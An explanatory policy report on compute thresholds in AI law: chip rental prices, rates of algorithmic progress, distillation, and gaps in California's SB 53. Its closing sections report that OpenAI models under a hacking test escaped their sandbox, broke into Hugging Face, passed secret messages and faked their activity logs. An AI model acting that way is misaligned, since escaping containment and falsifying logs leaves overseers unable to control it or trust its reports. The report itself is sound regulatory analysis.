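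Rents also depend on interest rates. Rike and Buchanan (2026) write in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays 7% on nearly all of its debt, but buyers of its bonds now want 15% to 16%. For an owner who borrows the full $26,000, a rise from 7% to 15% adds about 24 cents an hour in interest in the first year. Fear of a bust can therefore push rents up before any bust arrives, both by raising interest costs and by reducing the number of companies that can afford to build.

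Training competes with everyday use of AI for the same chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes computing prices, argues that older Nvidia chips keep their value because people can run freely downloadable models on them cheaply. The cheapest suitable downloadable model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. So a new generation of chips may not make the previous one cheap to rent, although most of the industry had expected it to.

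### Rents in 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, rents began rising in late 2025. By March 2026, the one-year H100 rent had gone from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, a rise of 38%. At the trend rate of progress, that cancels out about ten months of falling prices. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or similar chips left, and even 64 chips were hard to find. Some customers renewed contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before, so their price per operation had not fallen at all. The head of Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen by 15–20% since January.

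Prices then kept climbing, with some sharp swings. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that in early September, renting an H100 on Ornn's platform cost 22% more than a month earlier because companies that could not get enough of the newest chips settled for older ones. By mid-October, measures of the H100 price disagreed. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the median advertised price almost 30% above what customers were paying. The B200, a Blackwell chip, became even more expensive. *How Large is the AI Circle?* (Tunguz) gives an October price from Ornn, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers late November.

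| Date | Chip | Rent per chip-hour | Type of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn cloud price | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn cloud price | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Transactions | EconoTimes |
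| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
| 20 October 2026 | B200 | $8.77 | Ornn spot price | Tunguz |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

The table mixes different kinds of price, so it shows the direction of the change better than its size. The figures rise 61%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.74 a year later, but the first is for a one-year contract and the second is not. Short-term rents tend to be higher. In March, SemiAnalysis's spot index for the H100 was $2.82, a fifth above the one-year rent. If the same gap held in October, the actual increase over the year was closer to a third.

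Large customers also pay less than the quoted spot prices. Tunguz compares the $8.77 spot price for a B200 with the $5.27 that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, had negotiated by contract. According to 吳, S&P Global's commodity-pricing arm announced daily rental prices for Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips in December 2026. These may provide better data.

The September figures also show that renters got little of the improvement in chips. A B200 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it rented for about twice as much, so renters who switched got perhaps 10% more operations per dollar. In Epoch AI's purchase data, the closely related GB200 gives 76% more operations per dollar than the H100. While chips are scarce, their owners keep most of that gain.

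Renting H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $150 million to $250 million at mid-October prices, assuming the chips run at 40–50% of their peak 16-bit speed. A run at the European line costs a tenth as much. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

### What a glut would do

By the end of November there were signs that chip rents were starting to fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11, that Anthropic handed chips back, and that restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia looked likely to free up more. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups committed to more servers than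 they could use. But the market as a whole had not clearly turned. In the last week of November the price of the B300 fell, while the prices of the H100, H200 and B200 rose.

Suppose that investors lose confidence, AI companies fail or shrink, and their chips come onto the market at a fraction of today's rent. One way to judge the size of such a shock is to ask how long ordinary hardware progress would take to lower the price of an operation by as much. If rents fall to a fraction f of their present level and performance per dollar normally grows by 49% a year:

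months of ordinary decline = 12 × ln(1/f) / ln(1.49)

| Rent after the bust, relative to today | Months of ordinary decline | Range for growth of 66% to 36% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 9 | 7 to 11 |
| Half | 21 | 16 to 27 |
| A quarter | 42 | 33 to 54 |
| A tenth | 69 | 55 to 90 |

SpaceX's cut alone is worth about ten months. A fall in the H100's price from $2.74 back to its 2025 low of $1.70 would be worth 14 months. A fall to a tenth of the current price would be worth almost six years, and a run of 10^26 operations would then cost what a run of 10^25 costs now.

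Electricity costs would not prevent even a steep fall in chip rents. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for each chip costs 21 cents an hour, about 2% of the B300's rent in late November. The chips' original owner could not repay its loans if rents fell that far, but a company that bought the chips out of bankruptcy might still make money.

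Rents have dropped steeply before, as the H100's did in 2025 when supply grew and cloud companies competed for customers. In June, Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 price by about 44%, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2025), and by the autumn some smaller providers charged as little as $1.49 an hour. Amazon's cut alone equalled about 17 months of ordinary decline. The card's purchase price fell only from $28,000 in 2024 to $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. New chips were affected too. The B200 came out in September 2025 at a higher rent than its predecessor, the H200, but by November so many had reached the market that the difference was down to 28 cents, Tunguz found.

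Rents fell in that episode without a bust, so they could fall further in a real one. The dip was also short, with the one-year rent reaching its low in October 2025 and rising 38% over the next five months. A developer waiting for still cheaper chips would have missed its chance. But even a brief glut can have a lasting effect on which developers are above a threshold, because a model that crosses the line while chips are cheap stays above it when rents recover.

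A bust would also shrink budgets. If a start-up's investors halve its funding just as rents halve, it can afford the same number of operations as before. The gains would go to developers whose money does not come from the AI boom, such as government laboratories, some universities and profitable companies in other industries.

### What cheap chips leave out

A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 26,000 H100s running at half of peak speed for 90 days, and they have to be in one place because they constantly exchange results over a very fast network. The mid-October sample of advertised H100 prices had 36 listings from 34 providers. Cheap chips scattered across dozens of companies are good for running finished models or for small experiments, but not for a single run of that size. The European threshold takes only 2,600 chips over the same 90 days, and a modest developer is much more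 likely to find that many in one data centre.

Whether surplus chips come with a power supply depends on where they come from. If a failing AI company gives up a running cluster, the next tenant gets the electricity supply and cooling along with the chips. Chips from an unfinished data centre are of little use until someone finds a site with tens of megawatts to spare.

Long contracts are another obstacle. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories rent the largest clusters, of 50 megawatts or more, for four or five years at a time, and that most big providers want at least a one-year commitment. A developer that needs chips for three months but has to sign for twelve pays four times the rent its training run requires, unless it can use or sublet the chips for the other nine months. A provider may also want more than 20% of a long contract's price up front. A glut of chips would help most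 with this obstacle, because providers with empty clusters have to accept shorter terms and tenants with too many chips sublet them.

Developers still need skilled engineers to make good use of cheaper chips. The biggest clusters are often rented as "bare metal", without the software that lets an ordinary cloud customer start work at once, because AI laboratories have staff who can set up everything themselves and get more out of the hardware. A less experienced newcomer would probably achieve lower utilisation. If it ran its chips at 25% of peak speed, for instance, it would need twice as many chip-hours as a developer at 50%, which would cancel out a halving in rents.

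A shortage of training data, by contrast, doesn't keep a developer below the line. By the standard formula, a dense model with 340 billion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 50 trillion tokens. A developer with half that much text could reach the same count by training on it twice or by doubling the size of the model. The result would probably be worse than a model trained on 50 trillion different tokens, but the law would still cover it.

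## How fast do better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs?

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 a year from now, which moves it from the American threshold to the European one. Cheaper chips take almost six years to cut the price of an operation tenfold. Published estimates for language models differ widely, partly because they measure different things, and a developer working well below the threshold may gain less than these estimates suggest.

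### Estimating the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score and find the smallest training run that reached it in each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 a developer could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 1/44 of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

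Language models are harder to compare, because developers rarely train a new model just to match an old score. Researchers therefore collect many models, note the compute, release date and performance of each, and fit an equation to them. A simple version is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the improvement that extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods at a given date. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base year. A law could in principle use effective compute instead of raw training compute.

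The usual historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Performance here means loss on those texts. Their preferred equation is:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are the "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens, which the equation allows to grow exponentially with the release date. Fitting the equation gives the growth rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones with the same number of parameters and amount of data. The team tried about 90 variants of the equation and judged them by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

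The estimated compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten best variants together gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a 2024 study's estimate of a two- to sixfold improvement each year.

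Ho and his co-authors warn against extrapolating their rate too far. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, it implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, and they saw nothing close to that directly in their data. Developers also adopted better methods while raising compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho has since conceded, in the Epoch AI article, that the equation wrongly assumes every developer has equally good methods at any one time. By one calculation he cites, correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

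The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. It leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and everything a user can do to get better answers from a finished model, so it largely omits the methods behind much of the improvement since 2023.

### Benchmarks and followers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of text prediction. It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, then applied the simple equation above. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, each year.

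A small change in k changes that number a lot, and the researchers could estimate k from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 implies progress of fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Across the three generations, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold. If extra compute improves capability less than the researchers assume, better methods must account for more of the improvement.

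For a law with a fixed line, the more directly relevant question is how soon after a model above the line shows a dangerous ability someone can reproduce that ability with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how fast the compute needed fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that set a new record for low training compute and fitted a trend to them. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was close to 60-fold, which means the compute needed for a given score halved every two to three months.

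The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests.

But the rates from individual lines vary widely. One score gave 2.1 times a year and another almost 30,000, and some lines rest on only two or three models. A critic in the discussion below the article also objected that later developers tune their models to well-known tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Scher's overall estimate was lower, at 20 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's own forecast for the following year implied that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold on the same index, so the two disagreed less about the scores than about how much real ability they reflect. Ho and colleagues had used nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of ten times a year, but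 they considered it unreliable because the range was so wide (2 to 400).

Unlike the first developer, followers know the ability is achievable, may have read how to achieve it, and can train on the leading model's answers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, notes that progress may cut the compute for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. The rate at which followers cut compute therefore shows how quickly a known danger can spread below the line, but it is a poor guide to when a danger that no model has yet shown will first appear there.

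### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap between 2.7 and 60 arises because the lowest estimates stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, while the highest start in 2023 and include it. The treatment of distilled models also matters. Ho and colleagues removed them in 2025 because a student model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Scher kept them, reasoning that followers will in practice use whatever models exist. Scher's choice seems better for a law, since a distilled model can be dangerous whatever its origins.

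Several well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are between three- and fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them measure the fall in compute needed to train a model. A third measures the fall in compute needed to run a finished model, which is mainly due to distillation.

Much of the progress may come from sources other than algorithms in the ordinary sense, including better training data. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, though they came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design with improvements in open datasets between 2019 and 2025. On what it calls a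 naive reading, most of the progress came from better data. Anyone can download an open dataset, so these gains reach small developers quickly. Private data and closely guarded training methods spread more slowly. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic's McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of AI's recent improvement.

The other explanation is scale.

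### Gains that need large training runs

A scale-dependent innovation saves a larger share of compute in a large training run than in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such innovations by training small language models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Because the savings overlapped, using all the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

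They then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, switching from the LSTM to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training compute of the typical notable model of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

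Better algorithms lowered the compute a capability needs by a total factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, the factor may have been as little as 20 over the same period. That is about 1.3 times a year, slower than chips improved.

These extrapolations are bold because the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 operations, which puts the 2023 figure about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The total is also sensitive to the details, and an earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930 times. But other work supports the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

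To project efficiency gains forward, a regulator needs a rate measured against the methods in use when the line was set, which a rate that starts in 2012 does not provide. Developers had adopted the transformer well before 2023, when the United States first used a line of 10^26 operations, so a model near that line already includes the transformer's efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever larger models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

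Here is an example with invented numbers. A company develops a new training method and finds that, in a run of 10^26 operations, each operation is worth ten of the old kind. The multiplier halves each time the run gets ten times smaller. A run of C operations is then worth

C × 10 × (C / 10^26)^0.3

operations with the old method. Setting this equal to the compute that a capability used to need gives the amount it needs now.

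| Compute needed with the old method | Needed now, if the gain were tenfold at every scale | Needed now, with the scale-dependent gain | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10 times |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 times |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3.4 times |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 2.0 times |

Suppose a dangerous ability took 10^26 operations with the old method. The company would truthfully report a tenfold gain, and a regulator who relied on that figure would lower the threshold to 10^25, although 1.7 × 10^25 would be low enough. A developer limited to 10^25 operations gets the equivalent of 5 × 10^25, half of what the ability requires. But a developer using 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold, gets almost the full tenfold gain. Because the gain is smaller at smaller scales, a university benefits much less than a well-funded company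 that stays slightly under the threshold.

Small developers may not always lag. Mertens and colleagues found very fast progress at the lower end of the range. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in little more than two years. It fell almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Among major developers, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with the least compute, about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, but Nvidia made it by cutting down and distilling a larger model whose training isn't counted in that figure. Gundlach and colleagues mostly studied model design, so their results are compatible with these. Small developers seem to gain a lot from better data and from other people's large models, but not much from new designs.

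Past progress may also have helped large training runs more than small ones because the leading companies were looking for methods that worked at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers under a long-term limit on compute might find ways to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A legal threshold could have a similar effect if developers gained enough by staying below it.

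### Test scores and dangerous abilities

These estimates measure text prediction or scores on ordinary tests, not dangerous abilities. Even a model's usefulness can change without a matching change in text prediction. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it far more useful but does not make pre-training more efficient.

Abilities also improve at different rates in different models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on one that involved images, than the common scale of Ho and colleagues predicted. A September 2026 comparison listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page shows the same unevenness among frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

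Hacking draws on programming skill, which developers work hard to improve in their models, so the compute needed for a dangerous hacking model could plausibly fall faster than average. Biology is harder to judge because a developer can keep sensitive material out of the training data, which would make a model less dangerous without changing its compute or most of its scores.

### Distillation

The estimates so far compare a model's ability with the compute used to train it. Some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute the developer used elsewhere, which a law may or may not count.

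DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its larger teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. If a company distilled a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at DistilBERT's ratio, training the student would take 6 × 10^24 operations, below both the American and European thresholds.

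The European count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an existing foundation model. It does not mention teachers, and a student trained from scratch is not obviously a modified version of its teacher, so SB 53 also appears to leave out the teacher's compute.

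Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, though someone has to train a capable teacher first. If the teacher is above the line, the law at least covers the model in which the danger first appears, but it misses the copies, including any that an outsider trains on the teacher's answers.

### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Models also filter and grade data, and the developers of Kimi K2 used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

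The EU counts the compute used to generate private data of this kind. SB 53 doesn't address this, and a developer could argue that generating the data is separate from the training run. This could determine whether a model close to the line is covered. For example, if a training run uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations and generating its synthetic data uses another 25% of that amount, the total is 1.06 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model in California only if the compute for the data counts.

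Even the European rule captures only part of the benefit of training on a teacher model's output. Two teacher models of the same size take the same compute to run, but the stronger one produces better training data.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains for the least compute. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of that improvement came from letting o1 think for longer. With DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

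The EU and California both count compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give every operation the same weight. Epoch AI reports an estimate that, on some tests, the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 10% more of reinforcement learning would total 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. By that estimate, it would perform on those tests about as well as a non-reasoning model trained with 9 × 10^25.

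This gap may shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. In 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with fourfold to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training comes to make up most of a model's training compute, the total will rise along with the model's ability. But developers can also use reinforcement learning to train smaller models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

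It is less settled whether training compute includes the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this compute missing from regulatory counts. The Commission's general rule, to include whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, arguably covers some of it. SB 53 does not specify whether to count it.

### More computation when the model is used

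A trained model can often do better without any more training compute. Given more time, it can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. It can also do more with a web browser or a programming environment. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a model to outside tools and databases.

Neither the EU nor California counts inference, the computation that happens when someone uses a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing training-compute regimes and found none that attaches a duty to it. The European rule does count the operations a model uses to write an answer if the developer then trains on that answer, but not if the model writes the same answer for a user.

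Unlike training, inference has to be paid for every time a model is used, and returns diminish as the model thinks for longer. Longer thinking is therefore a poor way to match a much larger model on millions of everyday tasks, but the expense may hardly matter for a single dangerous task. Scher cites research in which AI-written cyberattack exploits cost about $24 for each success. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This decline is in the cost of use and partly reflects cheaper chips, so it is not another estimate of training efficiency. But it means that a user with a fixed budget can give a model below the training-compute threshold far more time to think each year.

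### From 10^26 to 10^25

If the compute for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

months = 12 / log10(r)

The table applies this to each estimate. Most of the models behind these estimates used far less than 10^26 operations, so every row assumes that a rate measured on smaller models also holds between the European and American lines. The follower rates are the most relevant for a danger that a leading model has already shown. At those rates, if the American line was about right for that danger at one point, the European line would be about right less than a year later.

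| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | What it measures | Months from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.3 times | Pre-training methods at 10^16 operations, 2012–2023 | About 100 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | Matching a 2012 image classifier, 2012–2019 | 51 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.1 times | Pre-training methods at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 37 |
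| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | Text prediction, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 28 (15 to 48) |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | MMLU-Pro scores, methods shared across the industry, 2023–2024 | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | Scores on 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 15 (7 to never) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | Judgement covering all training, including post-training | 12 (7 to 40) |
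| Scher, median | 16 times | Followers matching an earlier benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 10 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 times | Followers matching an earlier benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 7 |

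## What have the lines in force missed?

According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It is less certain whether any of them is dangerous. The year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, also fell outside California's reporting rules, but mainly because the law requires reports only of much more serious harm. Specialised biology models need little compute, and the laws' definitions probably exclude them whatever their size.

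Lowering the line to 10^25 would cover more Claude models but not the biology models, and it would not have made the break-in reportable.

### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret so as not to help competitors. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed some information about his company's. According to IT之家, he said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said most of the models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and some had taken much less. He acknowledged that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

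McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals. Frontier models had stayed below the 10^26 line, which was news. It is not surprising in itself that most of the models fell below it, because Anthropic also sells small, cheap models that nobody expected to come near it.

The disclosure would also mean less if it covered only pre-training, since reinforcement learning could then have pushed some of the models over the line. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified in a follow-up post that the figure includes post-training. It is unclear whether he also counted the compute for synthetic data or for teacher models, which could put a model at 9 × 10^25 operations over the line.

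In a reply in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed which models are which. He thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are an outsider's guesses, but the way he revised them is instructive. He had estimated that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (the ones that take part in processing each token) and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure he thought 450 billion and 60 more likely. By the standard formula, the old and new guesses give:

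6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A well-informed outsider previously estimated these models' training compute at three times California's line, but now puts it below the line. A regulator without the company's figures could easily make the same mistake. Under the new estimate, post-training could use up to 37% as much compute as pre-training before a model crossed the line.

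*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, includes Anthropic's pre-training loss curve. Loss has fallen over time. Kaplan measures it before reinforcement learning, so the underlying models must have improved, not just the later training. That is consistent with McCandlish's explanation that much of the progress came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

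There is some reason to trust the disclosure, because McCandlish used it to support Anthropic's proposal for a lower line, which he said would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But nobody outside Anthropic has checked the disclosure, and it makes the company's engineers look good.

### Were the missed models dangerous?

The most striking public evidence that a Claude model has a dangerous ability comes from Mythos Preview. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in August, reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during controlled tests. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies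 early access so they could fix their software first.

If Nesov is right that Mythos used more than 10^26 operations, the line caught the Claude model with the most alarming hacking ability and missed the tier below it. That would be a fairly good result if danger is judged relative to other models.

California's line looks worse by an absolute standard, because models below the top rank may be dangerous too. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It released Opus 4.6 under the same safeguards in February 2026. Nesov thinks Opus 4.6 probably fell below 10^26. If so, California's line missed a model whose developer could not rule out a serious biological risk. But failing to rule out a danger is far from demonstrating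 one, and the compute figure is a guess.

Highly capable models in the next generation could come closer to falling below the line. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If so, training an equally good model would now take about 10^26 operations, which is where the line is set.

The EU's line already catches some of these models. McCandlish expects a line at 10^25 to bring in more Claude models, so at least some of them must lie between 10^25 and 10^26, a range in which the EU presumes that models pose systemic risk.

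### A covered company with uncovered models

SB 53 covers a company if even one of its models is above the compute line. If Mythos or Fable crossed that line, the law covers Anthropic even though most of its models are below it, and Anthropic's revenue puts it in the group with the heavier duties.

However, most of those duties apply only to the company's frontier models, which are defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases an Opus model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. The California Legislature also asked large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, but didn't mention smaller ones. Anthropic publishes safety tests for its smaller models anyway, though SB 53 doesn't require it to.

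The state at least knows that such a company exists and can read its safety framework. SB 53 would not apply to an equally efficient developer that had never trained a model above the line, so the state would not have this information about it.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular safety standard. It requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If an Opus model falls below the line, California therefore loses only that required explanation.

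### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. SB 53, which had been in force for more than six months, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

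SB 53 has two thresholds, one for training compute (10^26 operations) and one for how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it. In IT之家's account, McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the reporting threshold instead. According to the article, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

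The text of the statute supports KQED on the main point. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

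Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in, or damage close to the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, so the first three do not apply.

The fourth is a closer call. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and as KQED points out, the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently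 did not think the incident qualified.

### Was it the line or the definition?

All four kinds of incident involve a frontier model, so the 10^26 line could have excluded the break-in as well. OpenAI has said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, but it has not published training compute for either. That compute can't be inferred from the models' ability, as a comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.5 shows.

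California seems to regard OpenAI as covered. In September the governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), asking for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". SB 53 uses "large frontier developer" only for companies with a model above the line. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to. The complaint makes sense only if OpenAI is covered. But a company can be covered because of one model and have an incident with another, as Anthropic's case shows, so none of this proves that the models in the break-in were above 10^26.

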